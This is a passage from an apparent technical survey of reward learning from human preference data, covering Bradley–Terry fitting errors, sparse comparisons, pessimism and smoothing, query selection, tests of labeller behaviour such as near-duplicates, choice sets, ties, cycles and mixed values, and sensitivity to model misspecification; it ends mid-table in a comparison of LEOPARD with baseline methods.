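For this case, Zhu and colleagues show that, with high probability, the typical error in the predicted reward gaps over the pairs in the dataset is at most proportional to √(d/n), ignoring a small term for the confidence level. For near-ties, the formula from the four-item example gives a typical error of 2√(d/n)/β. With d = 2,000 features, n = 40,000 comparisons and β = 1, this is 0.45, and cutting it to 0.1 would take 800,000 comparisons. The error is larger when the gaps are wide, though a good penalty can reduce it.

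Shared features also change which pairs are worth asking about. If there is one feature with a true weight of 1, and two responses differ by x on it, comparing them gives x²·p(1 − p) of information about the weight at β = 1. This is 0.0025 for a pair that differs by 0.1, 0.44 for one that differs by 2.4, and 0.17 for one that differs by 5. The closest pair is the best for measuring its own gap, but it gives almost no information about the weight because its responses barely differ on the feature. Pairs with a clear but not overwhelming difference are the most useful for fitting a reward model.

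Experiments by Sun and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained small networks on embeddings from six language models, with labels from a "golden" reward model, an existing model that stands in for human judgement. They used each trained network to pick the best of 500 responses and measured how much the golden reward improved. In one test, they generated ten responses per prompt and compared only the two in the middle of the golden ranking. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the choice of responses. Pairs of the best and worst responses worked much better.

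Two randomly chosen responses to the same prompt were about as similar in golden reward as the two middle ones, so ordinary data collection probably has this problem. Sun and colleagues instead compare responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in reward. With 40,000 labels and β = 1, this gave substantially better reward models than comparisons within prompts. The advantage was greatest when responses to the same prompt were similar, and mostly disappeared when they were diverse.

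A golden reward model can score answers to unrelated questions as easily as answers to the same one, but people may find it much harder to compare a good recipe with a mediocre legal summary, and a lower β could cancel the benefit of comparing across prompts. Sampling more varied responses to the same prompt avoids that risk. In Sun and colleagues' analysis, the share of correct labels depends on β multiplied by the spread of the rewards, so doubling the spread helps as much as doubling β. If the rewards for a prompt's responses are normally distributed, labellers are right 67% of the time when this product is 1 and 78% when it is 2.

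Sun and colleagues also varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 and, separately, raised β from 0.5 to 10, which lowered the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. They compared Bradley–Terry with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison without looking at its opponent. The classifier did better at every dataset size with β = 1, and its performance fell less as the labels got noisier. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Unlike Bradley–Terry's scores, the classifier's scores estimate how often a response beats the opponents it happened to meet, so they are suitable for choosing a response but not for measuring gaps.

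### Items with hardly any comparisons

The average error can be small even when a few estimates are very bad. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three items, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare a with b 1,000 times and a with c once. The gap between a and b is easy to estimate, but there is a 27% chance that c wins its only comparison. If it does, ordinary fitting puts c infinitely far above a, and an agent that maximises the fitted rewards will choose c.

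Collecting more data doesn't help if c stays rare. Suppose each of n comparisons has a 1/n chance of being between a and c. The chance of exactly one such comparison is about 37% however large n is, and the chance that c wins it is again 27%. The chance of both is about 10%, consistent with the paper's theorem that the expected loss on new comparisons is arbitrarily large with probability at least 9%.

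Language-model data have many rare items, and Zhu and colleagues connect the example to a problem with InstructGPT. Its developers found that the reward model's loss on test data could start rising after one pass through the training data. Stopping after that pass limits the problem because each answer is then used to update the rewards only once.

### Why a policy finds the errors

Rare items matter more once an agent starts to optimise the reward. Suppose response b is 0.9 better than a reference response, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.1. Suppose also that 100 other responses are only as good as the reference, and their estimates have independent standard errors of 0.40. The highest of these 100 estimates will on average be 1.0 above the reference's true value. An agent that picks the response with the highest estimate will therefore often choose one that is no better than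 the reference.

Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove that this can happen with any amount of data. They construct a problem with four actions in which the agent that acts on the maximum-likelihood rewards loses at least 0.1 on average for every sample size above one. The √(d/n) bound still holds, but it limits the error only for reward gaps like those in the dataset, and the agent can choose an action that the dataset barely covers.

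Their remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest value still consistent with the data. In the example with 100 responses, a pessimistic agent could subtract two standard errors from each estimate. Response b then scores about 0.7 and the luckiest alternative about 0.2, so the agent chooses b. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic agent's loss shrank as the data grew, while the ordinary agent's did not.

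Pessimism only requires comparisons that cover the features of a good policy, and the guarantee is then relative to that policy. The choice of baseline also matters, because comparisons only reveal differences between rewards. Zhu and colleagues suggest measuring each policy against the most common feature vector in the data.

Their algorithm needs fixed features, so it doesn't apply directly to a neural network whose features are still changing. They suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model serves a similar purpose, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. This is plausible, but the penalty measures distance from the original model rather than uncertainty in the reward, so it will hold back a well-tested improvement as much as an untested one.

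### Penalties and soft labels

A squared penalty on the rewards has the most effect where the data are weakest. In the example with 1,000 comparisons of a with b and one of a with c, suppose a wins 731 of the 1,000 and c wins its only comparison. Adding 5 times the sum of the squared rewards to the total loss gives a gap of 0.97 between a and b, which is close to the true value of 1. The fitted reward for a is 0.40 higher than for c, even though c won their only comparison. If a had won it, the gap between a and c would be 0.54, so with the penalty a single answer makes little difference.

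The penalty has to be strong enough to correct the error. With a tenth of that weight, c's estimated reward is still 0.18 higher than a's. Testing the model on held-out comparisons may not reveal the problem, because c appears in about one comparison in a thousand, so a moderate error in its reward hardly changes the average loss.

Iterative data smoothing, which Zhu and colleagues propose, changes the labels instead. After each pass through the data, the algorithm replaces each label with a softer one, closer to the model's current prediction. A label of 1 might become 0.95, then 0.91. If a pair has been compared many times, the rewards move quickly and fit the answers before the labels have changed much. If it has been compared only once, the rewards barely move, and the label drifts towards the model's prediction until it no longer influences them.

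In the simplest case, this is the same as a squared penalty. Let each item have its own reward, with β = 1. In each step, the algorithm moves the rewards by η/n times the total difference between labels and predictions, and moves each label a fraction κ of the way to its prediction. Since the same differences drive both changes, the total movement of a reward is proportional to the total movement of the labels that affect it. The process stops when every label equals its prediction. At that point, for each item,

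(κn/η) · (final reward − initial reward) = sum of (original label − final prediction)

where the sum runs over the item's comparisons, and each label is 1 if the item won and 0 if it lost. The same equation gives the minimum of the ordinary loss plus κn/(2η) times the sum of squared changes in reward. Smoothing therefore pulls the rewards towards their initial values, and the ratio κ/η determines how hard.

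The equivalence is exact only for small steps, plain gradient descent and rewards that are linear in the parameters. The two methods can differ with neural networks. Zhu and colleagues report that smoothing improved on ordinary training both with neural networks and in simple simulations, but a developer should compare smoothing with a well-tuned penalty before concluding that soft labels have a special advantage.

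### Posteriors and ensembles

A Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible rewards given a prior and the judgements, shows which rewards are uncertain, whereas a penalty gives only a single estimate of each. Suppose that before any data the gap between two responses has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One judgement with β = 1 moves the mean to 0.41 but lowers the standard deviation only to 0.91, so the gap is almost as uncertain as it was with no judgements. After 25 judgements that split about evenly, the standard deviation falls to 0.37.

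Exact posteriors are hard to compute for neural networks. A common substitute is to train an ensemble of reward models from different starting weights or on different random resamples of the data. The spread of their predictions serves as a rough standard error.

Resampling works poorly for rare items. If c won its only comparison with a, some resamples will include that result at least once and others will omit it, but none will contain a win for a over c. With the stronger penalty above, the ensemble's predictions for the gap between a and c have a standard deviation of about 0.09, compared with about 0.38 for the posterior, so the ensemble would make c look well tested. Different starting points add some spread, but it depends on how the developer initialises the networks, not on the evidence. A pessimistic agent needs estimates of the uncertainty about rare items, but an ensemble is probably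 better at finding disagreements about familiar ones.

### Choosing the next comparison

A developer can collect more data where the estimates are weakest instead of correcting for thin data. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose difference in features the existing comparisons cover least. In the four-item chain, that pair is a and d. Another 25 comparisons of a and d turn the chain into a ring and cut the largest standard error from 0.69 to 0.40. The same number of comparisons of a and b would cut it only to 0.63.

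The rule uses only coverage, so it can select a pair whose answer is obvious. If the current estimates put a five units above d, comparing them again adds only about 0.007 to the information. Multiplying the pair's current variance by β²p(1 − p) corrects for this, because the product measures how much the answer would reduce the variance. The likelihood needs no correction when earlier answers determine the next question, but the usual standard errors become less reliable.

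All of these methods are limited by the responses available for comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several possible sources for the rejected response, including the policy in training, an earlier checkpoint, an adversarial generator and human writers, and notes that the choice of source determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. If the weaker response always comes from an old checkpoint, a reward model can do well by recognising that checkpoint's style. It may then be no help in choosing between two good responses from the current policy.

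With a fixed budget, researchers must also choose between collecting new pairs and repeating judgements. For estimating shared weights, 40,000 pairs with one judgement each are usually better than 10,000 pairs with four. The two designs give similar precision if the features capture everything that matters, but pairs also differ in ways the features miss, and only more pairs will average those differences out. Measuring disagreement still requires some repeats, so it is reasonable to repeat a small random sample of pairs.

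Asking for numerical scores is another option. Shah and colleagues prove that under normally distributed noise, the error shrinks at the same rate for scores as for comparisons, so the better choice depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. They tested this on seven tasks, with 100 workers per task. Comparisons derived from the scores contained more errors than direct comparisons in six of the seven. For circle areas, the error rate was 17% for derived comparisons and 6% for direct ones. Comparing was also faster than scoring in every task, typically taking between half and three-quarters as long.

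## Testing whether labellers behave as the model assumes

The error estimates so far assume that labellers choose according to the Boltzmann formula. If they don't, collecting more answers only brings the fitted rewards closer to the wrong values. The formula makes several assumptions about labellers, and a developer can test most of them separately.

### Near-duplicate options

Under Luce's rule, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. Researchers can test this by offering labellers the same two options with and without near-copies of one of them, and comparing the odds.

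People choosing between two equally good routes to a goal, one passing to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, might take each half the time. If two more routes are then added on the right that barely differ from the one already there, the Boltzmann formula with equal rewards gives all four routes a probability of 0.25. But people who think of the choice as left or right will still go left half the time and take each right-hand route one time in six. The odds of the left route over any single right-hand route are then 3 to 1, so the fitted reward gap at β = 1 is log 3, or 1.10, in favour of the left. Pairwise comparisons by the same people would give a gap of zero.

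*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) reports an online version of this test with 77 people. In the group that saw one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. In the group that saw one good route on the left and three on the right, 41% went left, whereas the Boltzmann formula predicts 23%. A reward model fitted to the first group's choices would score the left route 0.10 below a right one, and a model fitted to the second group's would score it 0.72 above.

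Bobu and colleagues report that the Boltzmann prediction fails at the 5% level. However, their test treats the first group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only about 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the p-value to about 0.08, so the study supports the objection but does not settle it.

To correct this, they propose a model called LESS, which divides each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options there are. In the example, each right-hand route keeps a third of its weight, and the probability of going left returns to 0.5. But the developer has to choose the features that define similarity and estimate how close two options must be to count as similar.

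LESS doesn't always help. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a mug, then checked how much the inferred reward depended on which alternative trajectories they sampled for the denominator. With one demonstration at a time, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model in two of the three tasks, mainly with small samples. The Boltzmann model was more consistent when they combined all twelve people's demonstrations. Nobody knew the true rewards, so these results don't show which model was more accurate.

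Near-duplicate options distort the model's probabilities in choices among more than two options, rankings and demonstrations, including RRPO's encoding. Pairwise comparisons avoid this because they have no third option to duplicate. Suppose a demonstration is 2 units better than each of 100 almost identical agent trajectories. The formula gives the demonstration a probability of 7%, but people who saw the 100 trajectories as one option would choose it 88% of the time. The demonstration would have to be 6.6 units better for the formula to match that rate. A developer can easily reduce the distortion by keeping one trajectory from each cluster of near-copies.

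Duplicates also matter when a developer fits rewards to pairs and then uses the rewards to predict choices among many responses. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) considers adding the message "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat", and argues that ignoring such near-synonyms can create incentives to generate undesirable messages.

### Options the labeller never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses a shopping example to introduce errors in the assumed choice set. A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

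The error can reverse a ranking even if people overlook an option only some of the time. Let a, b and c have rewards 2, 1 and 0 again, with β = 1, and suppose people notice a in only half of their choices. They will pick a in 33% of choices, b in 49% and c in 18%. A developer who assumes that they always saw all three will fit a reward for a that is 0.38 below b's instead of 1 above it. The fitted gap between b and c will still be correct.

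Freedman and colleagues simulated grid worlds in which a person demonstrated the best path in their own choice set and a robot interpreted it using a different set. They measured regret, the true reward that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's choice set. When both sets contained the best path, average regret was within 0.04 of zero. When only the robot's set contained it, average regret was 0.23 if the robot's set also included every path in the person's set, and 2.06 if each set had paths that the other lacked. In that last case, the person's choice can be the worst path in the robot's set, and the robot then learns the opposite of what the person wants. A few extreme cases raised the 2.06 average, and the largest regret was 24.7.

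Some of these errors cancel out. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same path from either set and the two sets are as likely to be swapped as not. Each loss from the mistake is then matched by an equal gain when the sets are swapped.

They suggest that developers should err towards assuming a large choice set, since this avoids the worst case. That seems reasonable for a robot that knows little about what people can do, but it isn't safe in general. Assuming too large a set causes the peanut mistake. It also causes the mistake in another of their examples, where a person considers only paths that end at the goal and the robot wrongly infers that the person rejected a safer path that ends elsewhere.

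The most direct test is to ask labellers which options they considered. A choice from outside the assumed set also proves that the set is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on some safe behaviour. The usual fix is to show people an explicit list of options, but this limits the choice to what fits on a screen.

Labellers shown an explicit pair may still not consider both items properly. For example, they may read the first of two long answers carefully and skim the second. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that when evaluators' attention is uneven, the Bradley–Terry fit can converge on the wrong rewards even with unlimited data. A more flexible reward model won't fix this, because the fault is in the labels.

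### Whether people judge rewards or decisions

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare clips by the total reward in each. This leaves out where the agent is at the start and end of a clip. For example, an agent might lose 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. If one clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal and another shows it taking two steps away, both have a total reward of −2. The model therefore predicts an even split, but most people would presumably prefer the first clip.

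Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = best total achievable from the start − (reward in the clip + best total achievable from the end)

The clip that approaches the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The one that moves away ends seven steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting negative regret in the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives the first clip a probability of 0.98.

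To find out which model people follow, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each road square cost $1 or $2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. For each pair, they picked the better clip, said the two were equally good, or said they couldn't tell. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

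The regret model predicted held-out answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the answer the person gave, so neither model predicts individual answers well. Answers of "equally good" account for some of the loss, since each has a loss of at least 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people's preferences still depended on where the clips started and ended.

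The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. Knox and colleagues divided the preferences into equal batches and trained a separate reward function on each. The regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the total-reward model with batches of about 18 to 90 preferences, but both always did with batches of about 180 or more. They had also collected a second round of comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model. Without those comparisons, that model led to worse behaviour than acting at random.

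Regret is harder to compute because the best achievable total reward depends on the reward function the developer is trying to learn. Knox and colleagues approximate this total by taking the best result from a fixed set of policies, which requires a simulator or a good model of the environment. The regret model also assumes that labellers recognise optimal behaviour and that they approve of a sensible gamble even when it goes badly, which someone who judges by outcomes won't do.

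Developers can also try to change how labellers behave instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests training and interfaces designed to make people follow a chosen preference model. In one experiment, people saw the calculated regret or total reward of each clip. This can show whether people can follow a model, but calculating those numbers for a real task requires knowing the reward.

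The same paper notes that the distinction largely disappears when a language model's response counts as a single step. The regret of a response is then the best reward achievable for that prompt minus the response's own reward. The best achievable reward is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when they are compared. It wouldn't cancel in comparisons between responses to different prompts, or between early parts of an unfinished conversation.

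### Slips and the shape of the noise

When labellers compare pairs, testing whether their noise is normal or Gumbel has little benefit, because telling the two apart would take thousands of answers to easy questions.

A constant rate of careless answers is much easier to detect. If 10% of answers are chosen at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, 200 comparisons at a reward gap of 5 should produce about 11 mistakes, compared with one or two under Bradley–Terry. For this test, the developer needs pairs whose order is already clear, such as a correct answer and an obviously broken one.

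A Bradley–Terry fit that ignores labellers' slips shrinks large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. If labellers choose at random 10% of the time, a fit to unlimited judgements of a single pair shrinks a true gap of 1 to 0.89 and a true gap of 5 to 2.8. Adding a slip rate to the formula corrects this, but if the rate is too high, the formula will underestimate how reliable people are. For example, an assumed slip rate of 10% caps the predicted win rate at 95%, so a pair on which people agree 98% of the time would have an infinite fitted gap.

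A more general approach gives each response a probability distribution over rewards. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case of such a model under particular assumptions about the distributions. However, pairwise answers alone can't determine the extra noise parameters.

### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to "equally good". Counting a tie as half a win for each side keeps the tied comparisons, but it biases the fitted reward gaps if labellers treat ties as a separate answer. In Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the model, a tie has a weight equal to a constant ν times the square root of the product of the two items' weights. With ν = 0.5 and a reward gap of 1, labellers prefer the better item 60% of the time, prefer the worse one 22% of the time, and call a tie 18% of the time. Counting each tie as half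 a win shrinks that fitted gap to 0.80, and it shrinks a true gap of 5 to 3.6.

Discarding ties leaves the odds between the two items correct under Davidson's model, but it wastes the evidence that the items are close. Fitting ν uses all the answers and adds only one parameter. It's worth checking first that ties become rarer as the fitted gap grows. If they don't, labellers may be using the tie button to skip difficult questions. Knox and colleagues offered a separate "can't tell" option for this reason and excluded those answers.

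### Cycles

Someone might prefer a to b for accuracy, b to c for clarity and c to a for brevity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives this use of different attributes for different comparisons as the usual explanation for cycles in human preferences. No set of rewards can reproduce a systematic cycle. If each of the three preferences holds 80% of the time, Bradley–Terry will fit equal rewards and predict 50% for every pair. Its average log loss will be 0.69, whereas predicting the true rates would give 0.50.

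Cycles alone aren't enough to reject the model, because noise produces them too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured cycles in language models' judgements of long answers to questions, and found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. If each comparison were an independent coin flip, a quarter of triples would be cycles, and Boltzmann-rational comparisons gave 13% in the running example. The rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how close the answers were in quality.

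A better test uses win rates from repeated comparisons to check strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then a beats c at a rate no lower than the larger of those two. It holds for every model that adds independent noise from the same distribution to fixed rewards, so a violation rules out both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's normal model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested several language models on several datasets, including moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Every combination of language model and dataset violated the condition significantly (p < 0.01).

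These are tests of language models, so they matter directly to developers who use language models as labellers, but they only suggest what a similar test on human labellers might find.

To represent cycles, a model can score pairs instead of items. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes general preference models, which give each pair a score s(a, b) equal to −s(b, a) and convert it to a probability. In the 80% example, the score would be log 4, or 1.39, for each step around the cycle. These models have no reward to maximise, so researchers instead look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy chooses each item a third of the time. The lack of a reward is a serious drawback for a developer who wants one number for each response, unless the cycles are common and strong.

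### Labellers with different values

Pooling people's preferences can create a cycle even if no individual's preferences are cyclic. Suppose a third of people rank the items a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b. Then two-thirds prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a.

Pairwise answers from anonymous labellers can also hide disagreement. Suppose 60% of one population always rank three items a, b, c and the other 40% always rank them c, b, a. In a second population, everyone ranks them a, b, c but gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, however large the gap between the items. Both populations choose a over b, b over c and a over c 60% of the time, so their answers can't distinguish them. Yet choosing a would give 40% of the first population their least favourite item, while everyone in the second would get their favourite.

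Rankings would reveal the difference, because nobody in the first population ever puts b first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the different types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise preferences. In this example, asking the same question twice and comparing each person's answers would also work, since people in the first population never contradict themselves.

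A Bradley–Terry fit to either population would predict win rates of about 57%, 57% and 63% for the three pairs. With enough data, the developer could detect the misfit, because odds of 1.5 to 1 at each step should give 2.25 to 1, or 69%, between a and c. But the developer can't tell from the test which population they have.

The usual way to handle labellers with different preferences is to fit a separate reward function for each of several hidden groups and estimate which group each labeller belongs to. This requires more answers from each labeller and a guess at the number of groups. It also doesn't determine whose reward the agent should maximise. No choice of likelihood can settle that, because it is a question about fairness.

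### How much a small modelling error can distort the reward

No model of human choice will be perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives only slightly wrong rewards. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study this question for rewards learned from demonstrations. They measure the error in the human model by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

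Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that, for any dataset with continuous actions, a person's choices could be arbitrarily close to the assumed model while their true reward is far from the fitted one. In the constructed example, the person's behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

Their second theorem gives a bound when the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c:

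expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence)

Better human models then guarantee a tighter bound on the reward error. But the bound is on the squared error, so halving the maximum error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. The bound is also weak when c is small.

In pairwise comparisons, the same divergence between labellers and the model shifts the fitted reward gap more when the curvature is low. Suppose a pair has a true gap of 10, and labellers err once in 150 judgements instead of the once in 22,000 that Bradley–Terry predicts at β = 1. The divergence is only 0.027, but the fitted gap is 5. At a true gap of zero, the same divergence moves the fitted gap by less than 0.5. The curvature for a pair is its Fisher information, which is 0.25 at a gap of zero and 0.00005 at a gap of 10.

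Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators with several flaws, such as short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the world works. They also trained a model to imitate ten people playing a game called Lunar Lander, then treated that model as the true human. In each case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model of the demonstrator approached the true one. This is encouraging, but each task had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad. A reward model with thousands of parameters can go wrong in many more ways.

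Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues' distance between parameters is a poor guide to behaviour, since two reward functions can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Their own measure depends only on how the reward functions rank policies. They prove that, under this measure, no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a small reward error when the observed behaviour deviates slightly from the model.

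If a is 0.01 better than b, people choose it 50.25% of the time at β = 1, and a shift of half a percentage point reverses the fitted order. Because the measure ignores the size of the rewards, this reversal counts as a complete failure, even though choosing b over a loses only 0.01 in reward. If the labeller is very noisy, however, an equally small shift could hide a large difference in reward.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, or in the model of how actions change the environment can cause large errors in the inferred reward. In the Boltzmann model, an error of any size in β is harmless because it only rescales the reward. All these results concern observed policies, not rankings. They describe the worst case over all possible reward functions, so they rule out a general guarantee but don't show that typical errors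 are large.

Learning the human model from the same data as the reward still requires some assumption about people from outside that data. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to recover both a person's reward and their way of choosing from a single dataset.

### Why the formula often works anyway

The Boltzmann model takes little compute to fit, and with simple reward functions its loss has no local minima that aren't global. Most corrections to the model add parameters that small datasets can't determine. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that a well-chosen β can account for part of the effect of some biases, such as short-sightedness.

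The order of the fitted rewards is less sensitive to a wrong noise model than their sizes are. If labellers compare every pair equally often and the true win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, better items win more comparisons in total. A Bradley–Terry fit with a separate reward for each item ranks items by total wins, so with enough data the order is correct even if the model assumes the wrong noise distribution. This guarantee covers slips and normally distributed noise, but not cycles, overlooked options or labellers who judge the wrong thing. It also no longer holds if some pairs are compared much more often than others.

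The fitted reward can have a useful meaning even when the formula is wrong. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that if the preferred and rejected items are independent of each other in a given context, the Bradley–Terry reward is the logarithm of the ratio between an item's frequency among preferred items and its frequency among rejected ones. An item three times as common among preferred items as among rejected ones has a reward of log 3, or 1.10. The reward depends on which items the developer chose to compare, so it may change if those items change.

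### Checks on real labels

The best place to start is a calibration check, which groups held-out pairs by predicted reward gap and compares the predicted and observed win rates in each group. Holding out whole pairs keeps repeats of a training question out of the test set. With 400 answers in a group and a predicted rate of 88%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. Opposite errors can cancel in the overall figures, so the comparison needs repeating separately for each topic and labeller.

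Asking labellers the same question twice shows whether the noise comes from randomness in each person's answers or from stable differences between people. If everyone has the same 73% chance of preferring a to b each time they answer, one person's two answers will agree 61% of the time, and so will the answers of two different people. If the variation comes from stable differences, one person's answers will nearly always agree, while agreement between people stays at 61%. About a hundred repeats are enough to distinguish these cases. The repeat should come some days later, with the options in the opposite order, since people may remember their answer or favour whichever option comes first.

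To test Luce's rule directly, labellers can judge some items both in pairs and in sets of three. If the rule holds, both formats should give the same reward gaps between items. Changing the wording of the question tests whether labellers are judging what the developer intended. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four wordings on language models that chose between films, with 4,000 comparisons per wording for each model. In one wording, the models had to choose the film that would suit an audience instead of the better film, and the researchers expected this to give a different ranking. Including such a wording shows whether the test can detect a change at all.

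The film study compares the observed rate of cycles with the rates in two simulations that keep the same pairs and number of comparisons. The first simulation replaces every answer with a coin flip, and the second draws answers from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. The observed rate is evidence against the model only if it exceeds the rate in the second simulation.

| Result | Likely cause | First thing to try |
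|---|---|---|
| Win rates level off below 100% at wide gaps | Slips | Add a slip rate |
| Predictions are too extreme at every gap | Overfitting | Strengthen the penalty |
| People agree with themselves much more than with each other | Different values or fixed biases | Record who answered, and fit groups |
| Gaps differ between pairs and sets of three | Near-duplicates or overlooked options | Remove near-copies, or use pairs |
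| More cycles than the fitted model produces | Several attributes, or mixed groups | Ask about each attribute separately |
| Rewording the question changes the ranking | People are judging something else | Rewrite the instructions and retrain labellers |

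## Judging the fitted reward by the behaviour it produces

A reward model can pass every check on its labels and still produce an agent that behaves badly. The checks cover only the pairs somebody chose to compare, whereas training pushes the agent towards whichever available behaviour earns the highest reward.

### A good fit that picks the wrong action

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of this using the likelihood from T-REX, a method that learns from ranked demonstrations. An agent can take action a, b or c, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. One demonstrator always takes a. Two others nearly always take b, say 95% of the time, and otherwise take a. A fourth always takes c. The data are three comparisons, each ranking one of the first three demonstrators above the fourth.

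All three comparisons agree with the true rewards, but none compares the first demonstrator with the two who favour b. Kim and colleagues score each demonstrator by expected reward, and they require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. Under the true rewards, the likelihood of the comparisons is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.73 = 0.19. Putting all the reward on b raises it to 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.26, the maximum. An agent that maximises the fitted reward will therefore always take b, whose true reward is zero.

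An ordinary squared penalty leads to the same mistake, so the mistake does not depend on Kim and colleagues' requirement that rewards add up to 1. Adding 0.1 times the sum of the squared rewards to the loss gives fitted rewards of about 0.60, 0.86 and −1.46. These order all three comparisons correctly, and the comparisons contribute only 0.31 to the loss, well below log 2. Brown and colleagues' theorem guarantees the correct order for ranked pairs when the loss is that low, but the agent's mistake concerns a pair that nobody ranked. Action b gets a higher reward than a because b dominates two of the winning demonstrations and a dominates only one.

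One more judgement would mostly fix this. Under the original constraint, adding a preference for the first demonstrator over one of the two who favour b raises a's fitted reward from 0 to 0.94.

Kim and colleagues instead put an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and keep only the reward functions that satisfy every bound. This rules out the wrong rewards here, but only because the method takes as given that the first demonstrator is optimal, information that T-REX doesn't have.

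### Agreement on rankings and the agent's score

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward, so they can check how well a fitted reward agrees with it. The trajectory alignment coefficient compares how two reward functions rank the same trajectories. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Kharyal and colleagues computed it for R4, their method based on ranking mean squared error, and for four other methods on three tasks.

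On Walker-walk, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, ranking the five methods by coefficient gave the same order as ranking them by their agents' final scores. On Cheetah-run, one method was last on both measures, but the order of the other four by coefficient was the exact reverse of their order by score. PEBBLE, a method that learns from pairwise preferences, had the highest coefficient, 0.88, but its agent scored 464, while R4 had a coefficient of 0.60 and its agent scored 748.

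There are at least two possible explanations. Kharyal and colleagues used trajectories from training, and if they tested each method on its own agent's trajectories, a strong agent may have produced many similar ones that are hard to rank. A reward can also rank whole trajectories correctly but distribute the reward over their steps in a way that is hard to learn from. Testing every method on the same trajectories would remove the first problem but not the second, which can be detected only by training an agent.

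### LEOPARD's scores

Brown and colleagues trained agents on four simulated tasks: Half Cheetah (a two-legged runner), Ant (a four-legged walker), Lunar Lander and Cliff Walking. They ran each combination of task, method and feedback 16 times with different random seeds. Each run had eight rounds, which alternated between fitting the reward model and training the agent. They calculated the final scores with the true reward, which the agents never received.

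In the main comparison, each method learned from preferences and positive demonstrations. One baseline was adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP), which combines a preference loss with a model trained to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's. The other was the usual pipeline of fitting a reward to demonstrations with DeepIRL and then adjusting it with preferences, as in RLHF. The table gives mean scores and standard errors, using the best training setting for each baseline on each task. The last column shows the best result from either AILP or DeepIRL using demonstrations alone.

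| Task | LEOPARD | AILP | DeepIRL, then RLHF | Best baseline, demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 ± 386 | 25 ± 226 | 1,540 ± 374 | 1,790 ± 162 (DeepIRL) |
| Cliff Walking | 670 ± 116 | −172 ± 74 | 1 ± 163 | 849 ± 102 (DeepIRL) |
| Lunar Lander | −140 ± 50 | −684 ± 32 | −1,720 ± 548 | −100 ± 5 (AILP) |
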